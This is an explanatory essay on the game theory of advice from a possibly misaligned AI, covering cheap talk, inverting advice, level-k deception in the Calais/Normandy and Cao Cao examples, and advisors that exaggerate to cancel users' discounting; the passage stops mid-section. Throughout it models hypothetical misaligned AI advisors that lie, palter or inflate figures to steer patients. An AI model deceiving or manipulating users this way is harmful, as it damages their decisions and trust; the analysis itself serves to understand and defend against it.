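# Can distrust of an AI advisor be exploited?

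## Advisors, decision makers and the ways of distrusting advice

People ask AI systems for advice on matters they cannot easily check themselves, such as medical treatment or software security. Some of these systems may be misaligned, meaning that their aims differ from their users' aims. A user who suspects this has to decide what to do with the advice, but an advisor that can predict how a suspicious user will react may choose its words accordingly. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has dealt with versions of this problem since at least the early 1980s.

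A patient must choose between treatments A and B, and she does not know which is better for her. She describes her case to an AI system, which recommends A. The AI is the *advisor* (the "sender" in game theory), the party that knows more and sends a message. The patient is the *decision maker* (the "receiver"), who reads the message and acts. An aligned advisor wants her to do well, while a misaligned one has other aims. For example, its developer may profit from sales of A or, in the extreme case, it may want her to do badly. She cannot see which kind of advisor she has, but she can estimate the probability that it is aligned. This is the *alignment probability*, α, so α = 0.9 means she thinks the advisor is 90% likely to be aligned.

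Her *response rule* is her policy for choosing an action after each possible message, including those she did not receive. Those messages matter because an advisor that wants to steer her has to work out what she would do after each message it might send.

Suppose the AI's recommendation now includes a probability of 90% that A is better. Before asking, she put that probability at 50%. She can respond in five ways, and the table gives the probability she would act on in each case, both for this message and for a milder one.

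| Response | What the patient does | AI gives A 90% | AI gives A 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Takes the figure as it stands | 90% | 60% |
| Ignore | Keeps her own estimate | 50% | 50% |
| Discount | Moves halfway towards the figure | 70% | 55% |
| Invert | Reads the figure as the chance for B | 10% | 40% |
| Clip | Accepts figures between 25% and 75%, and treats anything beyond as the nearer limit | 75% | 60% |

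She can also discount advice by subtracting the exaggeration she presumes it contains. If she thinks the AI always adds 20 points in favour of A, she takes off 20. Clipping changes only extreme advice, making it less extreme. Her choice of treatment can depend on which method she uses. Suppose A has harsh side effects that she would accept only for a chance above 72%. The 90% message then leads her to choose A if she clips and B if she discounts by half.

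What the AI tells her is normally *cheap talk*, meaning that the message costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything, and can't be checked before she chooses. A *costly signal* is more expensive to send when it is false. A warranty is the usual example, because a maker of bad goods has to pay out on it more often than a maker of good ones. If the AI's developer promised to refund every failed course of A, the recommendation would become more like a costly signal, because the developer would expect to pay more refunds if it were false.

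How much the patient should believe cheap talk depends on how much her interests conflict with the advisor's. In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the advisor does best exactly when the patient does worst. Misalignment can also be partial. For example, an AI that earns its developer a commission on treatment A does best when the patient takes A, whatever her illness, so their interests coincide when A is the right treatment.

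An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Cheap talk always has at least one, called *babbling*, in which the advisor's statements are unrelated to the facts and the decision maker ignores them. She can learn nothing from such statements, and the advisor has no reason to make them informative if she ignores them. Where their interests coincide, honest advice that the decision maker follows is also an equilibrium. So is backwards advice that she always inverts, because the words mean whatever both parties take them to mean.

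### Why doing the opposite is tempting

That last case is the basis for the argument for inverting, which some call counter-steering. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions like this one the AI has been wrong 80% of the time, and equally often whichever treatment was better. A patient who does the opposite of what it recommends will be right 80% of the time. A recommendation of A is four times as likely when B is better as when A is, so it moves even odds to four to one in favour of B. If a source is right with probability p and the patient knows p, she can be right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A source is therefore worthless to her only when p is 50%, and one that is never right is as useful as one that is always right.

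Doing the opposite of what an advisor recommends works only when there are two options. With five treatments, "the opposite" has no clear meaning, and an advisor that is wrong 80% of the time is right 20% of the time, the same as a blind guess. Even an advisor that was always wrong would only let the decision maker rule out one treatment, leaving a one in four chance of picking the right one from the rest.

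The logician Raymond Smullyan wrote many puzzles about the two-option case, set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A traveller who knows she has met a knave can learn as much from him as from a knight by reversing his answers. If she doesn't know which she has met, she can ask, "If I asked you whether the left road leads to the village, would you say yes?" A knight truthfully reports the honest answer he would have given. A knave would have lied in answer to the plain question, and he lies again about what he would have said, so the two lies cancel. Both therefore say yes if the left road leads to the village and no if it doesn't, so the question works for any α.

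### Whether error is worth reversing

Advisors who are reliably wrong are rare, however, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, explained why in a 2007 essay. To be wrong about 80% of yes-or-no questions, a source has to track the truth as closely as one that is right about 80% of them. It must have the same evidence and draw the same conclusions, then give the wrong answer. *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, an entry about the argument on the online forum LessWrong, points out that somebody who answers true-or-false questions at random still gets half of them right, and that faulty reasoning does not produce "antitrue" conclusions that others can simply negate. *The second book of rationality* (2018), a summary of Yudkowsky's essays, repeats his comparison with a car, which will not go 200 miles an hour in reverse however badly its engine is broken.

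An AI that gives poor medical advice because it learned from poor data is like the broken car. The patient should ignore its advice, or discount it heavily if the AI still has some skill, but she has no reason to choose B *because* the AI recommended A.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought that Yudkowsky had overstated a correct point. In his 2011 reply, *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, he argues that learning why people make a claim can lower its probability. He imagines two respected archaeologists, both Mormons. One reports evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, the other that Zulus descend from Australian aborigines. The claims sound about equally unlikely, but Alexander would pay more attention to the one about the Zulus, because Mormons have a religious reason to assert Israelite descent whether or not it is true.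 If he then learned that a large community of Mormons believed in the Australian connection on scriptural grounds, he would lose interest in that paper too.

This is a narrower reply than its title suggests. Alexander says explicitly that the probability falls no lower than it was before anybody made the claim. In the terms used here, he defends ignoring or discounting a tainted source. A reader makes the case for inverting in a comment under his post, arguing that a speaker can be *anti-reliable*, as a pathological liar might be, and that her assertion of A is then evidence against A. Probability theory allows this, but *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, a philosophical paper, describes anti-reliable people as informative but "incredibly rare", whereas unreliable people are common and their opinions carry no information.

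That judgement concerns people who form false beliefs, whereas a hostile advisor may hold true beliefs and say something else. Yudkowsky left room for such a case in a passage that Alexander quotes, which says that the existence of flying-saucer cults could count as evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress the cults. Somebody's making a claim is evidence against it only if something connects the claim's falsehood with their making it. A wish to mislead provides that connection, but stupidity does not. A misaligned AI that knows a great deal of medicine has what it needs to give reliably wrong medical advice.

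A low α is still not enough to justify inverting. Let an aligned AI name the better treatment with probability p and a misaligned one with probability q, and let the patient start from even odds. The chance that the recommendation is right is then

αp + (1 − α)q.

Suppose p is 0.9 and she is very suspicious, with α at only 0.2. If the misaligned AI ignores her case and names a treatment at random, q is 0.5 and the recommendation is right 58% of the time, so she should follow it despite her suspicion. If the misaligned AI knows as much as the aligned one and always names the treatment it believes is worse, q is 0.1 and the recommendation is right 26% of the time, so inverting it makes her right 74% of the time. Her distrust is equally strong in both cases. Her best response depends on how she expects a misaligned advisor to behave, and it is much harder to get evidence about that than to feel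 suspicious.

### When free information can hurt

In both calculations she does better by listening than by tossing a coin, and a theorem supports this result. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected payoff of a lone decision maker who reasons by Bayes's rule, revising her probabilities in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted what she has seen. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the idea in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner in Hosiasson's 1931 paper.

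The proof is short, and Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets it out before attacking it. Call the possible acts A₁, A₂ and so on, and the possible answers to some question E₁, E₂ and so on. Write P(Eₖ) for the probability of an answer and U(Aⱼ | Eₖ) for the expected payoff of an act given that answer. Someone who acts without learning the answer must pick one act to serve for all of them, and can expect

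maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · U(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

Someone who learns the answer can pick the best act for each, and can expect

Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ U(Aⱼ | Eₖ).

The maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima, so choosing with the information is at least as good as choosing without it. If the better treatment counts as 1 for the patient and the worse as 0, she expects 0.5 without advice. With a source that is right 80% of the time, she expects 0.8. She also expects 0.8 with a source that is wrong 80% of the time, since her best choice is the opposite of what it recommends. A source of pure noise leaves her at 0.5. Gregory Wheeler describes the result as a piece of Bayesian lore that one should never turn down free information, and says its supposed exceptions conceal some cost of learning.

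Schwarz thinks there are real exceptions, and the assumptions indicate where to look for them. Good assumed that the decision maker updates and chooses rationally, and that the answer does not change the value of an act in a given state of the world. A plot summary, for example, breaks the second condition for someone about to read a crime novel. Schwarz points out that the probability of each answer must also not depend on what the decision maker chooses.

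One of Schwarz's counterexamples uses Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle of decision theory. A predictor has put $1 million in an opaque box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player also to take a transparent box containing $1,000. Schwarz lets the player look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, and the predictor has taken into account how the player will respond to that offer. A player who looks will want both boxes whatever is in the opaque one, and the predictor, foreseeing this, will have left it empty. A player who declines to look and takes only the opaque box can expect the million. Under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how well things are likely to go given that one does it, the player should therefore refuse to look. That conclusion doesn't follow under causal decision theory, which counts only what an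 act brings about, though Schwarz has other examples that raise problems for it.

An advisor that chooses its message based on how the reader will respond is a more ordinary case that breaks the same condition. Good's proof treats the chance of each message, given the facts, as a fixed property of the source, like the error rate of a blood test. But an advisor, unlike a blood test, can become more accurate because the patient has resolved to do the opposite of what it indicates. Part of the theorem still holds. If the patient knew how the advisor picks its messages, and the advisor kept to that practice while she worked out her best response, she would do no worse than by ignoring it. But she can't rely on a figure such as "wrong 80% of the time" if it was measured under a different way of responding to the advice.

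A *fixed liar* is an advisor whose chance of saying "A" when A is better stays the same whatever the decision maker does with the message. Smullyan's knaves are of this type, and so is an AI that picked up a habit of wrong answers in training. A *strategic liar* chooses whichever message will produce the action it wants. If it wants a patient to do badly and she inverts its advice, it will tell her the truth. The double question that works on a knave doesn't help against a strategic liar, because the question relies on the advisor applying a fixed rule of lying twice. Past results can't distinguish the two types if every earlier patient followed the advice. If 80% of those patients ended up with the worse treatment, the advisor could equally well be either type. The difference first appears when a patient starts to invert the advice.

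## Following, inverting or ignoring an advisor whose interests are opposed

The damage a strategic liar can do to the patient depends on her rule for responding to its advice. Suppose that treatments A and B are equally likely to be the better one, and that the AI knows which it is. The patient scores 1 for taking the better treatment and 0 for taking the worse, so her expected score is her chance of choosing correctly. With probability α the AI is aligned and truthfully names the better treatment. Otherwise it is misaligned and names whichever treatment will get her to take the worse one.

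If she ignores the AI and tosses a coin, she scores 1/2 whatever it advises. If she follows its advice, a misaligned AI that expects this will lie. She then scores α, because she is right only when the AI is aligned.

Her score from inverting depends on whether a misaligned AI expects her to invert. If it thinks she will follow, it lies, and she picks the better treatment by reversing the lie. She then picks the worse treatment only when the AI is aligned, so she scores 1 − α. If the misaligned AI knows that she inverts, it tells her the truth. Both kinds of AI then name the better treatment, so she always takes the other one and scores 0. The table gives her scores for α = 0.4.

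| Response | A misaligned AI expects her to follow, so it lies | A misaligned AI expects her to invert, so it tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.4 | 1 |
| Invert | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ignore | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A patient with α = 0.4 thinks the AI is more likely to be against her than for her. If she assumes that a misaligned AI will lie, inverting its advice looks like her best choice, with an expected value of 0.6. But if the AI can predict her, it will lie when she follows and tell the truth when she inverts. Ignoring it is then her best choice, at 0.5, compared with 0.4 for following and 0 for inverting.

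Inverting the advice works only if the AI is misaligned and wrongly expects the patient to follow it. Let r be the probability that a misaligned AI expects this. Inverting scores r(1 − α), which is more than 1/2 only if r is above 1/(2(1 − α)). For α = 0.4, that threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. More suspicion lowers the threshold, but never below 50%, so even a patient who is certain that the AI is hostile has reason to invert only if she thinks it has probably misjudged her. The evidence that made her suspicious was about the AI's aims, and it may not help her estimate r, which depends on what the AI knows about her.

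These scores assume that an aligned AI keeps naming the better treatment however she reacts. If an aligned AI could predict that she would invert its advice, and was willing to say something false, it would say "B" when A is better so that she takes A. A misaligned AI would say "A" in the same situation. She would then be right whenever the AI is aligned and score α, the same as by following. Inverting would only change the language, with each treatment's name standing for the other. The economist Joel Sobel proves a general version of this for cheap talk in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019). Swapping the messages in any equilibrium, along with the receiver's reactions to them, gives another equilibrium with the same outcomes.

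So inverting the advice of an AI that predicts her is never better than following it. Inverting does as well as following if an aligned AI adapts to her, and much worse if an aligned AI tells the truth regardless.

### A response rule is a menu

A misaligned AI has the same control over a patient who follows its advice as over one who does the opposite, provided it knows which she is doing. To get her to take treatment A, it says "A" if she follows and "B" if she inverts. More generally, an advisor that knows how someone responds to each message can choose among all the actions its messages could produce. If the patient ignores the AI, she takes the same treatment whatever it says, so it can't influence her choice.

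The argument holds even if the misaligned AI is not totally hostile. Suppose it only wants to earn the commission on treatment A. If she follows its advice, it says "A" whatever her illness, and if she inverts its advice, it says "B", so she takes A either way. A is the right treatment half the time. With α at 0.4 and an aligned AI that always tells the truth, following therefore scores 0.7. Inverting scores 0.3, because she does the opposite of everything the aligned AI recommends.

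Menus also help to compare ways of responding to advice that comes as a probability. If the AI may give any figure from 0% to 100%, it can lead a patient to act on any figure in that range, whether the patient follows the advice or inverts it. A patient who starts at 50% and moves halfway towards the advice ends up between 25% and 75%, as does one who clips the advice to that range. A misaligned AI that knows the rule can therefore push either patient to 75% but no further. The two rules differ when an honest AI gives a moderate figure, because only the clipping patient adopts it in full.

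Economists call the problem of choosing the best menu *delegation*. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces it to Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis of 1978 and a chapter he published in 1984. A decision maker who lacks the facts, and who cannot pay the advisor to be honest, chooses a set D of permitted actions. The advisor learns the state of the world, θ, and takes the action in D that suits it best, y*(θ). If u is the decision maker's payoff, her problem, as *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states it, is to find

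max_D E[u(y*(θ), θ)].

The formula contains no messages. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart explain in *Simple Delegated Choice* (2022) that it doesn't need any, because a rule that turns an advisor's reports into actions without randomising can be written as a menu. Anesi and Seidmann point out in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2011) that a receiver of cheap talk who commits in advance to one reaction for each possible message faces the same problem as somebody choosing a menu.

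Their example is a jury. Many people believe that jurors would rather reach some verdict than none, and so may compromise on a lesser charge when the evidence on a more serious one is unclear. The judge restricts the verdicts they can reach, rather than letting them compromise and then trying to work out what the verdict meant. If they think the defendant may have committed murder but certainly did not commit manslaughter, they are not allowed to convict him of manslaughter.

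Holmström's decision maker deliberately commits to the menu of actions that is best for her. A patient whose habits an AI can predict has, in effect, also moved first, but she may never have thought about what those habits allow the AI to do. She might do better to choose a menu deliberately. Anesi and Seidmann find that when the advisor's bias is large enough, the best menu contains a single action, which means ignoring the advisor.

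### Why zero-sum cheap talk ends in babbling

Suppose the patient is certain that the AI wants her to do badly, so that α is 0 and the game is zero-sum. If she follows its advice, the AI will lie. If it lies, she should invert the advice, but then it will tell the truth, and she should follow again. None of these steps can be an equilibrium, because one side always gains by changing. The economist Vincent Crawford explains why in his lecture slides *Deceived while Rational?* (2019). An informative message would let the receiver raise her own payoff and so lower the sender's, so the sender would do better to make it uninformative.

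In equilibrium, she scores exactly 1/2. She can always get at least 1/2 by tossing a coin. The AI can hold her to 1/2 by always saying "A", because her response would then be unrelated to which treatment is better. The AI must do at least that well in equilibrium, so she can't score more than 1/2. If any message the AI sent moved her probability for A away from 50%, she could act on it and score more, so she can learn nothing about which treatment is better from the messages it sends in equilibrium.

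Some chance that the AI is aligned changes this result only if the chance is large enough. Take α = 0.4 again, with an aligned AI that always tells the truth. In equilibrium a misaligned AI lies five times in six and tells the truth once in six. The recommendation is then right with probability

0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5.

The patient may well be hearing honest advice, but she can't tell it apart from the lies, and on balance the recommendation gives her no information. If a misaligned AI always lied, the recommendation would be wrong 60% of the time, and she could benefit by doing the opposite. The misaligned AI prevents this by occasionally telling the truth.

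When α is above 1/2, the patient's best response is to follow the AI's recommendation. Even if a misaligned AI lies every time, a recommendation is right with probability α, so following is still best when the AI knows that she follows. A patient with α = 0.7 has serious doubts about her AI, but in this example she should still do what it recommends. The cut-off is 1/2 because the two treatments are equally likely to be better and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly taking A could kill her and wrongly taking B could not, she would need a higher α before following a recommendation of A.

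### Lying without deceiving, and deceiving without lying

Sobel defines lying and deception separately because a babbling AI may say false things without misleading anyone. A message is a *lie* if the sender believes its accepted meaning is false, regardless of how the listener reacts. A message is *deceptive* if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than some other message would have.

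To make "further from the truth" precise, write μ(· | m) for the listener's beliefs after message m, expressed as a probability for each possible state of the world. The message m is deceptive if there is another message n, after which the listener gives the true state some chance, such that

μ(· | m) = p · μ(· | n) + (1 − p) · ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no chance at all. The beliefs after m are the beliefs after n with some pure error mixed in.

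Suppose treatment A is better and the patient inverts. On hearing "A" she gives A a probability of 10%, and on hearing "B" she gives it 90%. If the AI says "A", it tells the truth but still deceives her, because "B" would have left her much closer to the truth. In the formula, p is 1/9 and ρ is certainty that B is better. Sobel also mentions that other researchers have documented *paltering* (using true statements to deceive) in everyday life and in the laboratory.

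If the patient's beliefs are the same after every message, no message can leave her further from the truth than another, so none is deceptive. Sobel makes a parallel point about *damage*, his term for a message that leads the listener to a worse choice than another message would have. A patient who acts the same way whatever she hears cannot suffer damage. Her beliefs may still be wrong, but the sender did not make them wrong. However, an aligned AI can't help her either.

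Sobel rejects the alternative of measuring deception against the listener's beliefs before the message, partly because a message could then count as deceptive without influencing those beliefs.

### Crawford's believers and inverters

People do fall for an enemy's cheap talk, although in equilibrium nobody would. In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) explains this by supposing that some players reason less thoroughly than an equilibrium requires. In his model, an attacker takes the advisor's role but announces a plan instead of giving advice. The attacker is about to land at Calais or Normandy, as the Allies were in 1944, and the defender, who is the decision maker, can guard only one of them. The table shows what the attacker gains, which is also what the defender loses.

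| | Defender guards Normandy | Defender guards Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker lands at Calais | a | 0 |
| Attacker lands at Normandy | 0 | 1 |

The number a is greater than 1 because an unguarded Calais is the more valuable target. The attacker first announces a landing place, which is cheap talk, and then both sides move at the same time.

If everyone ignores announcements, each side has to be unpredictable. The defender guards Normandy with probability 1/(1 + a). Calais is then unguarded with probability 1/(1 + a), and landing there unopposed gains the attacker a. Normandy is unguarded with probability a/(1 + a), and landing there unopposed gains 1. The attacker's expected gain is therefore a/(1 + a) at either site. By similar reasoning, the attacker lands at Calais with probability 1/(1 + a). For a = 1.4, both probabilities are 0.417 and the attacker's expected gain is 0.583.

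Crawford then lets each side contain several types of player. Among the defenders, *believers* guard the place the attacker names and *inverters* guard the other one. Among the attackers, *truth-tellers* announce Calais and *liars* announce Normandy, but both types land at Calais. *Sophisticated* players know how common each type is, but not which type they are facing, and choose the best response to the mixture.

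The categories of believer and inverter come from *level-k* reasoning, a theory of how people think about games that are new to them. It starts from a naive player at level 0. A level 1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level 2 player to level 1, and so on. Crawford reports that people in experiments usually stop after a few steps. For games with messages, he assumes that level 0 senders tell the truth and level 0 receivers believe them, because he thinks people first work out what a message literally means, even when it comes from an enemy.

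A naive defender believes the announcement, so an attacker who thinks one step ahead lies. A defender who expects the lie but reasons no further inverts the announcement. An attacker who expects the inversion tells the truth, and a defender who expects that believes the announcement again. Each further step reverses the behaviour, so somebody who has thought hard about the problem may act exactly like somebody who hasn't thought about it at all.

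The attackers who reason this way aim for Calais because they are sure they have fooled the defender. A liar expects the defender to believe the lie, and a truth-teller who has thought two steps ahead expects the defender to believe the opposite of what they are told. If either attacker is right, Calais will be unguarded.

### How the truth beats an inverter

Let a be 1.4, and let the defenders be 50% inverters, 20% believers and 30% sophisticated. Sophisticated attackers are rare, at 10%, alongside 50% liars and 40% truth-tellers. In equilibrium the sophisticated defenders always guard Calais. A sophisticated attacker therefore has these options:

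| Announces | Lands at | Defenders it beats | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters | 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers | 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 |

The attacker does best by truthfully announcing a landing in Normandy. This earns the attacker 0.8, compared with 0.583 when nobody heeds announcements, because every inverter hears "Normandy" and guards Calais, leaving only the believers to defend Normandy.

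Sophisticated defenders understand all this and still guard Calais. An attacker who announces Normandy is either sophisticated and will land there, or a liar and will land at Calais, and liars are five times as common. A sophisticated defender who moved to Normandy would therefore have a 5/6 chance of losing Calais, for an expected loss of 1.17. Staying at Calais carries a 1/6 chance of losing Normandy, for an expected loss of 0.17. They also guard Calais after an announcement of "Calais", because only truth-tellers in this population make that announcement, and they land where they say.

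These strategies match an entry in the table of equilibria in Crawford's 2001 slides on the model. The entry has four conditions, all of which hold here. Inverters must outnumber believers. The share of believers plus *a* times the share of inverters must be less than 1. Here the sum is 0.9, so a truthful attacker does better to target Normandy than Calais. The share of sophisticated attackers, which is 0.1, must be less than *a* times the share of liars, which is 0.7. Inverters must make up more than 1/(1 + *a*) of the defenders, and 50% is more than 41.7%. This last condition only determines what the attacker would have done after announcing Calais.

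Averaged over all the attackers, a defender who believes the announcement loses 0.7, one who inverts it loses 0.66, and a sophisticated defender loses 0.1. Inverters do slightly better than believers because liars outnumber truth-tellers. Sophisticated defenders do far better than either because they ignore the announcement and act on their knowledge that most attackers head for Calais.

If the shares are swapped, so that 50% of defenders are believers and 20% are inverters, the sophisticated attacker lies. It announces Calais, lands at Normandy and again earns 0.8. Crawford uses the same pattern to explain the Allies' feint at Calais before D-Day. A sophisticated attacker tells the truth or lies depending on which fools the larger group. An inverter is therefore safe from it when believers outnumber inverters, though truth-tellers still beat her. Inverting protected the patient in the same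 way, as long as the AI expected her to follow its advice.

If the larger group grows enough, the attacker also changes its target. With 70% inverters, 10% believers and 20% sophisticated defenders, it announces Calais and lands there, earning 0.98, compared with 0.9 for announcing Normandy and landing there. Crawford thinks such lopsided populations may be less realistic.

### Cao Cao on the Huarong road

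Crawford's example of a true message that defeats an inverter comes from *Three Kingdoms*, a Chinese historical novel by Luo Guanzhong. The general Cao Cao is fleeing after losing a battle and can take either the easy main road or the awful Huarong road. Kongming, who is pursuing him, waits in ambush on the Huarong road and lights campfires there. The smoke correctly suggests that soldiers are present. Cao Cao decides that the fires are a trick to keep him off the Huarong road, so he takes it and meets the ambush.

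In the novel, Cao Cao quotes the military texts, which advise that "a show of force is best where you are weak." Kongming relies on the maxim about "letting weak points look weak and strong points look strong".

He suggests that Cao Cao was at level 2 and Kongming at level 3. By this count, a level 1 receiver believes the message because the level 0 sender is honest. A level 2 receiver expects a lie and inverts the message, and a level 3 sender exploits this by telling the truth. The trick worked because Kongming thought exactly one step further than Cao Cao. If Cao Cao had been less suspicious, or had thought one step further himself, he would have believed the fires and taken the main road.

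Level-k reasoning explains why the fires were truthful, but not the choice of road. Other things being equal, both generals preferred the main road. If Kongming was sure that Cao Cao would invert, he could have lit his fires on the main road and caught him there. A truth-teller in Crawford's model would have chosen the equivalent plan, announcing Calais and landing there. Only a sophisticated sender settles for the smaller prize, because some opponents will ignore the message and protect themselves against the bigger loss. By that standard, Kongming behaved like a sophisticated player. The story is fiction, and Luo could make the trick succeed, so it illustrates the logic but doesn't show how often real commanders fall for such tricks.

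### When mixed strategies protect everyone

Inverters can be safe from attackers who know all about them, but only if other defenders make up for their mistakes. In this example, a is still 1.4, and the defenders are 30% inverters, 20% believers and 50% sophisticated. Sophisticated attackers are now common too, at 60%, with liars and truth-tellers at 20% each.

Suppose the attacker announces Normandy. The believers, 20% of defenders, go to guard it, and the inverters guard Calais. If the sophisticated defenders guard Normandy with a probability of about 43%, the chance that the attacker finds Normandy guarded is

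0.2 + 0.5 × 0.433 = 0.417.

If the attacker announces Calais, the inverters guard Normandy, and the sophisticated defenders join them with a probability of only about 23%. The total probability that Normandy is guarded is again 0.417. At that probability, the attacker's two landing places are equally good, so its expected gain is 0.583 whatever it announces and wherever it lands. It gains nothing by fooling the inverters, because the sophisticated defenders have shifted the other way.

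The sophisticated attackers likewise offset the other attackers' choices. Liars and truth-tellers always land at Calais, so the sophisticated attackers choose Normandy about 97% of the time, and they make the two announcements equally often. Calais is then the target 41.7% of the time after either announcement. Every defender loses 0.583 on average, whether she believes, inverts or ignores the announcement. In Crawford's tables, all types in such an equilibrium get the same payoffs as they would without communication.

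Sophisticated defenders can protect only a limited number of inverters. An attacker who announces Calais and lands there beats every inverter, whatever the sophisticated defenders do, and so is sure of at least 1.4 times the inverters' share of the defenders. If half the defenders are inverters, that is 0.7, which is more than 0.583. Protection is impossible once inverters exceed 1/(1 + a) of the defenders, or 41.7% here, and the same limit applies to believers. Protection also requires sophisticated defenders to have a reason to vary their choices. When sophisticated attackers are rare, sophisticated defenders do better by always guarding Calais, which leaves the inverters exposed.

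Crawford suggests a population might move towards the protected state by itself. Sophisticated players should become more common as long as they earn more than the rest. Once there are enough of them on both sides, their advantage disappears, and believers and inverters can survive alongside them. He also thinks level-k reasoning matters mainly when people meet in a new setting, because even very simple players can learn to play an equilibrium if they repeat an unchanging game enough times.

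All of this assumes that sophisticated players know the share of each type, but Crawford's shares, like the ones used here, are hypothetical. An attacker that misjudges the shares can do worse by trying to exploit them. Suppose it believes that half the defenders are inverters and a fifth are believers, when in fact half are believers and a fifth are inverters. It truthfully announces Normandy and lands there, expecting a payoff of 0.8. Half the defenders believe the announcement and are waiting there, so the attacker earns only 0.5, less than it could have expected if every defender had ignored announcements.

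## Discounting an advisor whose slant is known

Many advisors share most of the decision maker's aims but are somewhat biased in one direction. A stock analyst whose bank works for a company wants investors to value the company's shares a little too highly, and a professor writing a reference wants a student to get a slightly better job than the student deserves. People often know which way such an advisor leans and discount what they hear, but an advisor that knows the size of the discount can exaggerate by the same amount to cancel it.

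Take the patient who moves halfway towards the advice. She starts with a probability of 50% that treatment A is better, and the AI wants her to reach 70%. If it says 70%, she stops at 60%. It therefore says 90%, because halfway from 50 to 90 is 70. In general, a reader who starts at μ and gives the advice a weight of w ends up at (1 − w)μ + wm after hearing m, so an advisor that wants her to reach g says

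m = μ + (g − μ)/w.

Subtracting a fixed amount works no better. If she takes 20 points off every figure, the slanted AI adds 20 points to cancel the discount. An honest AI reports what it believes, so when its evidence supports 90%, it says 90% and she moves only to 70%.

Because probabilities stop at 100%, her discount still keeps the AI from pushing her past 75%. But she needs only 72% to accept A's side effects, so any claim above 94% will persuade her. If she gives the AI's claims a weight of one quarter, she can't go above 62.5%. The AI can then no longer persuade her to take the treatment, but neither can an honest AI, even when it is certain and right. When the quantity being estimated has no maximum, such as a future share price, discounting doesn't limit how far the AI can move her estimate.

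### When the advisor expects dilution

A client may also dilute an advisor's recommendation by getting a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a professional advisor whose client might consult an AI assistant such as ChatGPT. The advisor can predict the assistant's answer, perhaps by asking it the same question, but doesn't know whether the client will consult it.

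The client starts with an estimate μ. She treats each recommendation as an honest but imprecise measurement, and weights it by how precise she thinks it is relative to her own estimate. These weights are r_A for the advisor and r_P for the assistant. If she hears only the advisor's figure m, she settles on

(μ + r_A·m)/(1 + r_A).

If she also hears the assistant's figure s, she settles on

(μ + r_A·m + r_P·s)/(1 + r_A + r_P).

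The advisor wants her final estimate to be as close as possible to a goal g, measured by the average squared distance. The goal may be the truth or whatever suits the advisor. Let p be the probability that she consults the assistant, and let t = r_P/(1 + r_A) be the assistant's influence relative to that of the advisor and her own estimate combined. The advisor's best recommendation is then

m* = g + (g − μ)/r_A + Δ·(g − s), where

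Δ = (1 + 1/r_A) · pt / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p].

The second term cancels the effect of the client's own estimate. With r_A = 1 and no assistant, the formula gives 70 + 20 = 90, as before. The third term counteracts the assistant by moving the recommendation away from the assistant's figure. Suppose the assistant will say 60, the client trusts it twice as much as the advisor (so that t = 1), and she consults it half the time. Then Δ is 0.4 and the advisor says 94. The client ends up at 72 if she doesn't consult the assistant and at 66 if she does.

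The advisor counteracts the assistant more when the client is more likely to consult it. As the client's relative trust in the assistant rises, counteraction rises and then falls, peaking at t = 1/√(1 − p), or about 1.4 in this example. The advisor has little to counteract when the assistant has little influence, and little power to counteract it when it dominates the client's estimate. If t stays fixed while the client trusts the advisor more, Δ falls, because each point of exaggeration moves her estimate further.

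The advisor's remaining loss is

p(1 − p)t² / [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p] · (g − s)².

The advisor's loss is zero if the client never consults the assistant, and also zero if she always does. If she always does, the advisor says 110 and she ends up at exactly 70. (If figures were capped at 100, she would end up at 67.5.) A second opinion therefore gives her no protection against a slanted advisor that can predict both the opinion and how she will use it. She is hardest to steer when she consults the assistant with probability 1 − 1/(t + 2), which is two thirds here. The advisor also loses more when the assistant's answer is hard to predict, or when the client trusts the assistant more because she thinks it knows private facts about her. If the advisor's goal is the truth, however, the client shares these losses, because the advisor's counteraction then corrects the assistant's errors.

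Liu and Sinchaisri assume that the advisor knows p, μ and both weights, that its figures have no upper limit, and that the client keeps averaging and never asks why the advisor said 94. When they fitted weighted averages to the forecasts of 69 people who had seen two recommendations, about a third of the weight stayed on each person's first guess. This is some evidence that people average in a new task, but a client who deals with the same kind of advisor for years may learn to recognize what the advisor is doing.

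### Crawford and Sobel's model

Suppose the decision maker knows the advisor's slant and uses it to work out what each message must mean, and the advisor knows that she does this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the paper that founded the study of cheap talk, finds the equilibria of this game.

In the standard example, the patient chooses a dose, a. The best dose for her, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 on some scale, and only the AI knows it. Her loss is (a − θ)². The AI's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it always favors a dose b higher than the best one for her, perhaps because its developer earns more from larger doses. The patient knows the value of b, which is called the AI's *bias*.

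Exact advice can't be sustained in equilibrium. If the person choosing the dose could work out θ from each message, the AI would send the message for θ + b and get the dose it wants. Vague advice can be sustained, because exaggerating would then change the dose by more than the AI wants.

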